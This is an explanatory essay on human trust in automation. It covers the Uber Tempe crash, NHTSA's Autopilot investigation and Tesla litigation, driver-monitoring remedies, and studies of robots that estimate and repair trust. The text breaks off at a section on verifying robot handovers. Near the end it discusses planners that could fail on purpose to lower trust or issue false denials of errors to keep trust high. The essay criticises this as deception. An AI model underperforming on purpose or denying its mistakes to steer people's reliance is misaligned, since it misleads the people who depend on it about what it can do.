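Uber's engineers worried that the system would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. They therefore programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden change in braking. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that the wait had begun. If the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits after the wait, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

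The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her. By a rough calculation, full braking at the system's limit from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have cut this to about 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second, so the car would still have been doing more than 30 mph. Removing the one-second wait would therefore have done little unless Uber had also relaxed the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Uber made both changes after the crash.

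Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Both companies thought the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance. However, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

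### The operator and the company

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

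The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, so she had plenty of experience of looking away safely. But we can't tell from one operator's behaviour how much of the distraction came from the system's good record and how much from her willingness to break the rules.

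The evidence against the company's supervision is clearer. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator therefore had no colleague in the car who could have told her to put the phone away.

Uber also filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers therefore knew that operators used their phones, and the number who broke the policy was probably higher than 18. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of the operator in the Tempe crash before the crash.

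When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention as they drove, left Volvo's safety systems on and limited the cars to 25 mph. The Volvo systems and the lower speed would have helped even if both operators had looked away.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Test operators are paid to watch the road, and Uber could discipline them if they did not. Nobody supervises Tesla's customers when they use Autopilot in their own cars. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

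The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, first investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a Model S hit a tractor-trailer in May 2016. NHTSA closed the case without finding a pattern of safety defects. By then, Tesla had added a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for causes rather than legal defects, concluded that the driver's overreliance on the automation had contributed to the crash.

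NHTSA opened another investigation in 2021 and examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets aside 377 of them because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot was unrelated to the crash. Among the rest, the most important group is the 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

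For 109 of these frontal crashes, the investigators could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. In the 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

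These figures are strong evidence that the drivers who crashed weren't watching the road well enough. They don't show that Autopilot makes crashes more common, because drivers without it also look away and crash. Tesla's records are too incomplete to show whether it does. The company mostly receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

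The drivers in the frontal crashes had passed Tesla's checks for driver engagement even though they weren't paying attention. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, then switched Autosteer off if they persisted. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. A driver who has to choose between steering alone and leaving the steering to the car has less reason to stay involved.

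In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane, and 43 of these drivers crashed within five seconds. This is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which functions are active. It's a failure of trust calibration even if the driver knows exactly what Autosteer can do, because she relies on it when it's off.

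### The recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and described a remedy intended to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency would open a new investigation into the effect of the recall. More frequent warnings could get drivers to touch the wheel more often without changing what they expect the car to do, so a test of the recall needs to measure crashes and attention as well as whether drivers respond to the warnings.

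NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which still needs a supervising driver. The Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА reports in *САЩ прекратиха разследване срещу Tesla за дефект в 2.6 млн. коли* that the agency has upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. That stage usually comes before a possible recall.

### The Benavides verdict

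In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report that relies on Electrek.

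After the verdict, Tesla pointed out that the driver's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In November 2026, it was urging the appeals court to throw out the award, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects contributed and that the driver was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

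Other groups disagree about how the verdict would affect future designs. A manufacturers' association argues that it would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

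A driver can be both reckless and misled. Reaching for a phone at 62 mph is risky whatever the driver believes, but he is more likely to do it if he thinks the car will stop by itself. The jury's division of responsibility allows for both causes, though we can't infer from one case how often drivers have that belief.

### The name "Autopilot"

NHTSA criticized Tesla's name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, whereas other companies use words such as "assist" or "team". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

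An administrative judge agreed with the DMV. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, and gave Tesla 60 days to act on its use of "Autopilot". SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* reproduces the DMV's later statement that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension. Tesla had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

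In February 2026, Tesla sued to reverse the ruling and regain the right to use both names. Tesla argues in its filing that nobody could buy or use the features "without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", according to the Los Angeles Times. Tesla also says the DMV never proved that the names actually confused consumers, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026).

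Since 23 January 2026, new Teslas in North America have come with adaptive cruise control only, and customers who want the car to steer have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions against Tesla over its self-driving claims.

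Survey evidence gives the DMV's argument some support. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems, giving them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any of the other four. However, these drivers hadn't seen the warnings that Tesla shows its customers.

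Many owners are too confident in their cars' automation even though they have seen the warnings. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) report a survey of about 600 people for the IIHS. They found that 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot but lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so a system's name may matter less to regular users than how it drives and what it allows them to do. The three groups may also have differed before they bought their cars, because people who want a self-driving car are more likely to choose one that seems close to it.

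### What the remedies change

A remedy can change what drivers believe about the car, how closely they watch the road, or only the behaviour that the car measures.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A more modest name | Belief, mostly before the driver has used the system | Months of smooth driving may outweigh it |
| A sensor in the steering wheel | The measured behaviour | A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone |
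| A camera that tracks the eyes | Where the driver looks | She may see a hazard and still expect the car to stop |
| A display of the system's uncertainty | Belief, from moment to moment | The system may be wrong without registering any uncertainty |
| A takeover request | Attention, once the system has detected a problem | It comes too late, or never, if the system misses the problem |
| Locking out drivers who ignore warnings | The cost of looking away | It affects only the lapses that the car detects |

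### Showing the driver the car's uncertainty

*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested a display that continuously showed how well the car could drive itself. Fifty-nine Swedish drivers used a simulated automated car in snow, some with the display and some without it. Drivers with the display trusted the car less and, on average, took over faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road.

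Helldin and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, because drivers could use the display to decide when they needed to watch, though it would be a failure if judged by attention alone. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' trust had more temporal specificity. The lower trust ratings are weaker evidence of better calibration, since drivers can also trust a car less than its performance warrants.

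A driver who relies on the display has to trust the system's estimate of its own uncertainty as well as its driving. If the estimate misses a hazard, she is worse off than a driver who was watching the road. The Tempe system repeatedly changed its label for the pedestrian between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, and a display could have treated those changes as a sign of uncertainty. But the operator was looking at her phone, so the car would have needed a sound to get her attention, without sounding every time the label changed for a bush or a parked car.

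### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Drivers may fail to act even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

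These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object. An eye-tracking camera could not have corrected that belief, because they were already looking where they should. Explaining the system's limits to them wasn't enough either, which weakens Tesla's argument that clear statements to customers solve the problem. The test track may have contributed, because people there can reasonably assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt, and some may have been willing to hit a bag.

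Cameras still have an advantage over steering-wheel sensors because they measure attention more directly. If Uber had used cameras to monitor the Tempe operator in real time, they could have detected her long looks at her phone and alerted her. But the Super Cruise survey suggests that cameras don't correct drivers' mistaken beliefs about what their cars can do. More than half of the users surveyed were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, even though Super Cruise tracks drivers' eyes.

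### Asking the driver to take over

A takeover request is a signal that the driver must start driving. It matters most at Level 3, where she is allowed to read while the system drives. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task.

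A driver who takes over quickly may still swerve into another car, because she can grab the wheel within a second but need longer to see which lane is free. Because previous experience helps, experiments with repeated takeover requests probably overstate how prepared a driver is when her first request comes after six months.

In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond, however noticeable the sound. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before the impact, which might have given the operator just enough time to brake.

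### Warnings that drivers learn to dismiss

Earlier and more frequent warnings would probably include more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore them, as the dishwasher's owner did.

The IIHS reported in 2024 on 14 people who used a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Around half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers usually responded within a few seconds, and fewer of the warnings escalated after the first week.

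These drivers had learned that they could stop the warnings by nudging the wheel, without looking up. The warnings got them to do what the car measured, but gave little assurance that anyone was watching the road. Making the warnings louder wouldn't solve this problem, because the drivers weren't ignoring them.

A better rule would use a camera to warn only drivers who have looked away for more than a few seconds, and stop the warning when they look back. This would reduce false alarms and make looking back at the road the easiest way to stop the warning. Victor's experiment suggests that some drivers would still look up and wait for the car to act. Automatic emergency braking may help these drivers more than another reminder, since it can slow the car even if they do nothing.

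## A robot that estimates its partner's trust and acts on it

A robot could estimate how much a particular person trusts it and choose its next action partly for the effect on that trust, whereas a car's attention warnings usually follow the same rule for every driver. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a planner that estimates and acts on trust in this way for a robot arm clearing a table. They published a journal version in 2020.

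The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm starts towards an object, the person can either let it continue or clear the object herself. The team scores points for each result.

| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could handle everything on the table, but people new to it often stopped it from taking the glass.

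### Trust as a hidden quantity

The robot can't observe trust directly, so Chen and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning a series of actions when something important is hidden. The planner gives each possible level of the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, a probability and revises the probabilities after every observation. The main observation is whether the person steps in. The planner then picks the action with the best expected score over the rest of the task.

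The planner needs a model of how trust changes and a model of how trust affects what people do. The first is

θ_(t+1) ~ N(α_e θ_t + β_e, σ_e)

where θ_t is trust before the event e, such as the robot clearing a bottle or the person taking over the glass. N is a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation given in the brackets. Each kind of event has its own α, β and σ.

The second model is

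b = S(γ_j θ + η_j)

P(person lets the robot continue) = S(b r_success + (1 − b) r_failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with object j, and the two r values are the scores for success and failure. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The person is therefore more likely to let the robot continue when she expects that to score more than zero, which is the score for stepping in.

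The researchers fitted the models to data from 76 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and stayed level or fell slightly when the person stepped in. The model with trust predicted people's choices only a little better than one in which their belief in the robot never changed (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). The trust model's three extra parameters could account for that improvement (p ≈ 0.11 by a rough test).

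### Why the robot starts with the bottles

Suppose that γ is 1 and η is −3 for every object, that each success adds one point of trust, and that trust stays the same when the person steps in. These numbers are invented, but combined with the real scores, they give the following chances that the person lets the robot continue.

| Trust | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 27% | 5% |
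| 4 | 68% | 60% | 44% |
| 5 | 71% | 78% | 83% |

If a person with a trust of 3 sees the robot reach for the glass first, she will almost certainly stop it, and her trust will stay at 3. If it clears a bottle first, her trust rises to 4. A second bottle raises it to 5, and there is then an 83% chance that she lets the robot take the glass. Allowing for the chance that she stops it at a bottle, a robot that never drops anything averages 2.9 points for two bottles and a glass if it takes the glass last, and 1.4 points if it takes the glass first.

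The bottle column shows a weakness in the formula. A bottle is worth at most one point, so the calculated chance that the person lets the robot take it can't exceed 73%, however much they trust the robot. But Chen's participants let the robot take bottles even when their trust was low.

The planner also has to consider what each action will reveal about the person's trust. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that trust is 3 or 5. If the person lets the robot take a bottle, the probability of 5 rises only to 53%, because most people would allow that anyway. If she lets it take the glass, the probability rises to 95%. The riskiest object is therefore the best test of trust, but trying it early will often lose the team three points.

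### Two experiments with a robot that never failed

Chen and colleagues compared their trust planner with one that assumed people's behaviour wouldn't change during the task. The second planner went for the highest scores first, so it began with the glass and left the bottles until last. The trust planner began with the bottles and finished with the glass. It estimated trust without using participants' questionnaire answers.

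In the online experiment, 101 people worked with the trust planner and 100 with the other planner. The trust planner's group stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, ten with each planner. In the trust planner's group, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The team's score was significantly higher with the trust planner in both experiments. The choice of planner explained about 4% of the variation in scores online and 38% in the laboratory, although the laboratory figure is unreliable because so few people took part.

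The experiments are good evidence that the order of the objects matters, but weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust, because they didn't test a fixed rule such as "bottles first, glass last", which a programmer could have written. Estimation would be more useful if some people were ready to trust the robot with the glass at once and others needed to see more of its work first.

Average trust over the task didn't differ significantly between the planners. The researchers attribute this to early successes raising trust more than late ones, so people who let the robot take the glass at the start came to trust it much more. The trust planner's advantage was that people already trusted the robot more by the time it reached for the glass.

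### When more trust makes the team worse

A robot that tries only to maximize trust may spend time impressing someone who already trusts it enough. Chen and colleagues compared that strategy with their own in 10,000 simulated runs. Their own scored significantly higher, but the choice of strategy explained only about 0.3% of the variation in scores. On this table, both strategies usually lead to the same behaviour.

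Maximizing trust does much more harm if the robot is unreliable. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the robot always clears bottles without dropping them but breaks half the glasses it lifts, so the team loses three points on average each time it attempts a glass. The person's trust is 5, and one bottle and one glass are left. If the robot clears the bottle well, she becomes even more likely to let it take the glass, and the team averages −1.97 points. If it drops the bottle on purpose and this lowers her trust by one point, the average rises to −1.67.

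Chen and colleagues note that their planner could fail on purpose in this way to lower excessive trust. But a deliberate failure makes sense here only because the robot has to try to clear the glass. If it clears the bottle and leaves the glass to the person, the team averages 0.71. The robot could also tell her that it often breaks glasses. If a planner drops things on purpose, its designer should probably give it more options.

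The robot succeeded every time in both experiments, so they tested only how to overcome undertrust. Chen and colleagues left failures for later work.

### What a robot can say after an error

Most research on changing people's trust concerns what a robot says after it fails. The table uses the statements from a box-loading experiment with 164 people, described in *Robots who goof* from the University of Michigan School of Information.

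| Repair | Example | How it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | Expresses regret, so that the person thinks better of the robot |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | Gives a cause, from which the person can judge whether the error will recur |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | Changes what the person expects in future |
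| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | Moves the blame elsewhere |

Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because these categories overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of a single apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on "apologies" may therefore have tested very different statements.

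Researchers also disagree about whether a robot should accept blame or point to an outside cause. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* reports that Kim and colleagues found that, after errors of competence, an apology restored more trust if it accepted the blame. Bai and Chen found that blaming outside factors worked best in a navigation task, according to *When Robots Say No* (2025).

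People's ideas about robots may explain some of the disagreement. An apology may seem empty to someone who thinks robots can't feel regret. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested this with 400 people, who checked boxes chosen by a simulated warehouse robot. Before the task, participants rated the robot's ability to have experiences and act on intentions. For most of them, the robot then picked three wrong boxes out of ten and either apologized, promised to improve, denied the error or stayed silent. The researchers concluded that how much of a mind people saw in the robot affected how well apologies and denials worked.

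*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), summarizing earlier studies, reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as errors accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than simpler repairs do. If the robot hasn't improved, people who stop believing its promises are calibrating their trust well.

### When to apologize

A robot can also try to repair trust at the wrong moment. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a guide robot make a mistake in a simulated office before an emergency. The robot apologized, promised to do better or gave people extra reasons to trust it. Fewer people followed it when it did this right after its mistake than when it waited until the emergency.

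Nayyar and Wagner (2018) set out to explain this effect in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* People may have half forgotten an early apology by the time they choose an exit, while a later one gives them a reason to trust the robot as they are deciding. If so, that moment is also the best time for the robot to mention a limit. "I haven't checked this exit" would be more useful at the junction than in the lobby ten minutes earlier.

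In the *When Robots Say No* experiment, the explanation came even earlier, while the robot was still performing the action that damaged trust. This timing might stop a person from misreading behaviour that has a good reason, such as a robot refusing to enter a wet corridor. It can't help if the robot hasn't detected its own error.

### Four messages from a delivery robot

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) combined trust repair with an estimate of hidden trust. Online participants played hospital workers delivering medicine. In each of 60 rounds, they either sent a robot on its own or steered it themselves, and then counted coloured shapes. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

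The researchers recruited 19 people and analysed data from 16 of them. Their model treats trust as either high or low and infers it from whether people send the robot. It then estimates how each event changes trust.

| After | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| A successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
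| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |

Of the robot's messages, denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, and the long explanation was best at repairing trust that was already low. But a single successful delivery repaired low trust about twice as often as the long explanation did. The robot always said something after a failure, so the study can't show whether any message worked better than silence.

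The estimates are also based on few events. Even if participants had sent the robot every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times for each message if all four were equally common. A 10% chance of recovery would then mean at most about six recoveries.

The long explanations combined a cause with a remedy and a promise, so their benefit may not have come from the extra detail. One, for example, gave a smudged camera as the cause and added that a member of staff had cleaned it, "so this won't happen again". The robot's success rate stayed at 75%, however, so the most effective repair gave people a false picture of its future performance.

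Repairing trust made participants' choices worse, at least by the study's own scoring. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. Sending the robot therefore earned 12.5 points on average, less than half the reward for steering it. The robot would have had to succeed more than 87% of the time to be worth sending. People with high trust almost always sent it, so by this measure they were overtrusting it. (Steering also took effort, which the points may not fully reflect.)

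The model's estimates rose with people's own ratings of their trust. On the fitted curve, an average rating of 3 out of 10 corresponds to about a 16% probability of high trust, and a rating of 7 to about 82%. But the model may treat steering as stronger evidence of low trust than it is. In the model, high trust becomes low 86% of the time after someone completes a delivery by steering, which Mangalindan and colleagues attribute to a lack of confidence in the robot. A participant who had worked out the scoring would also have steered, regardless of how much she trusted the robot.

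### A robot with a sad face

An apology can make a robot seem nicer without making it seem much more capable. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it reported how many bricks were left in storage. The robot showed a happy face after a success, and after a scripted failure it showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance.

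| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | Fetching bricks | Reporting the count |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust had been 65.3 before participants saw the robot work. The researchers report that the apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the other task. No group saw the failure without an apology, so some of this recovery might have happened anyway as the shock wore off.

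After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth rose to the high 70s. Competence ratings, which had fallen from the 70s to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s. This is fairly reasonable, since an apology isn't evidence of skill. But it means a friendlier manner can raise an overall trust score even if people still doubt that the robot can do the job.

### Is steering trust manipulation?

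A robot that chooses its words for their effect on someone's trust may be treating that person's judgement as one more thing to control. In the delivery study's model, the probabilities don't depend on whether a message is true. If a designer gave a planner using this model the study's four messages and told it to keep trust as high as possible, it would deny its errors to people who trusted it and give long explanations to people who didn't.

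Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. They see no ethical problem in a truthful denial, such as telling a nurse that nobody was there to receive the medicine. A planner would need a strict rule against deceptive or blame-shifting denials, because otherwise it would rate a false denial as an easy way to prevent a loss of trust.

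False denials may also fail when people can check them. Participants in the delivery study could not tell whether the room information was wrong. In Esterwood and Robert's task, people compared the serial numbers themselves, so they could see that the denial was false. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that denial sometimes does worse than saying nothing, and differences like this may help explain why.

Deliberate failure is also deceptive. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes Danaher's distinction between lies about the outside world, which can include false denials, and concealment of a robot's internal states, such as its intentions or programming. A robot that drops a bottle on purpose conceals its intention. Chen's model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. If they learned that it sometimes failed on purpose, they could no longer take its failures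 as evidence of its ability, and the model would stop predicting their behavior well.

Esposito and colleagues think some deception can benefit the person deceived, as when a rescuer plays down an injury to keep someone calm. They suggest giving robots apparently involuntary signs that reveal a lie. This seems a poor safeguard for someone deciding whether to rely on a robot, because people would have to notice the signs and understand them. The researchers themselves say most such signs are unreliable even in humans.

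The best reply to the charge of manipulation is that a robot can't avoid affecting trust. An arm that reaches for the glass first changes how much people trust it, even if its designer never considered this. On this view, designers should choose the effect deliberately and aim for well-calibrated trust.

That reply justifies some influence, but not every method. The bottles-first order led Chen's participants to a correct conclusion, since the robot could carry the glass. But lifting plastic bottles is weak evidence about wine glasses, and the same order would build just as much trust in a robot that broke half the glasses. To calibrate trust well, the planner would need the robot's true success rate with each object and a separate trust score for each, because with a single score, clearing a bottle also raises the estimate of how much people trust the robot with glasses. Chen and colleagues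 acknowledge that trust may have several dimensions.

A designer could also ask whether the robot's influence would still work if the robot told the person about it. A robot can say "I'll start with the bottles so you can see how I lift things", which gives the person a reason to watch and leaves her free to stop the arm. If it said "I'm dropping this bottle so that you'll trust me less", the drop would not have its intended effect, because she would know it was deliberate.

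Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) raise a different, sociological objection to the whole project in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* They argue that trust between people involves obligations on both sides and the possibility of betrayal. A robot can disappoint someone but can't betray her, so what roboticists call trust may be reliance. This distinction matters less for predicting whether she stops a robot's arm than for deciding whom she should blame. If a robot falsely denies an error, the people who wrote or approved the message are responsible. Wacquez and colleagues note that social robotics has mostly ignored people's trust in the institutions that build and deploy robots.

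### Other people and other tasks

Chen's models transferred fairly well from videos to a real arm. The researchers fitted them to data from online participants and used them unchanged with people who came to their laboratory, where the planner still reduced interventions. But both experiments used the same objects, scores and robot, and people's choices varied widely around the model's predictions.

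A model fitted to one group may also start with the wrong estimate of another group's trust. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated a 94% chance that participants began with low trust, and suggested that their age and the failures they had seen during practice might be responsible. Hospital staff who had watched a polished demonstration could mostly start with high trust. The model's first few decisions would then be poor, until it had enough data on the staff's choices to correct its estimate.

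People may also react differently to trust repair. In the construction study, the 12 participants aged 18 to 24 regained trust after the apology but soon lost some of it again, while the eight aged 25 to 30 kept it. The apology did not raise the trust of the five people with the most positive attitudes to robots. Naderi and colleagues suggest adapting repairs to different users, but these groups are much too small to support rules based on age, so a robot would do better to learn from each person's responses.

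Transfer to a new task is harder because people with the same level of trust behave differently when the stakes change. Participants in the delivery study sent the robot less often when it had several rooms to visit, even though its success rate was the same as for one room. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the POMDP method to a robot that encounters incidents as it moves through a workspace and that a person may take over. Trust in that model depends on which incident occurred, how the robot handled it and whether the person took over. The method can therefore be used for a new task, but engineers still have to specify the events and collect new data on how people respond to them.

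Chen and colleagues hoped that a trust model learned on one task might transfer to a related one, but left this for future research. A useful test would fit the model to people clearing a table and then use it, without new data, on the same people loading a dishwasher. Researchers would need to include a robot that sometimes breaks things, and count how many of people's good interventions the robot prevents as well as how many unnecessary ones.

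## Verifying and testing a robot that hands objects to people

A planner that manages a person's trust needs an accurate estimate of how often the robot succeeds, and the robot's makers need that estimate before anyone works beside it. Handing over an object is a useful test case because the robot can fail in two opposite ways. It can let go too early and drop the object, perhaps on someone's foot, or hold on so long that the person has to tug at it or give up.

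Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool studied how to verify and test handovers using BERT2, a humanoid torso with two arms that helps a person assemble a table. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes the handover procedure. The person tells the robot to start. It picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person says they are ready too, looks at the object and pulls on it gently. The robot then checks whether the person's head is turned towards the object (gaze), whether someone is pulling on it (pressure) and whether the person's hand is on it (location). It should let go only if all three checks succeed.

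### The requirement as a formula

The main safety requirement is that the robot shall not hand over the object if the person isn't ready. A computer can't check that sentence until someone has defined "ready" and "hand over". Webster and colleagues therefore wrote it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Slightly simplified, their formula is

G (¬(gaze ∧ pressure ∧ location) → ¬release)

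G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The whole formula means that the robot never releases the object unless all three conditions hold.

A robot that never let go of anything would satisfy this formula perfectly, so the researchers added a second requirement:

G ((gaze ∧ pressure ∧ location) → F release)

F means "now or at some later moment". Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement safety (nothing bad happens) and the second liveness (something good eventually happens). The researchers also set target success rates for handovers, 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. Other requirements, such as a speed limit near people, drew on international robot standards.

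### Checking every state of a model

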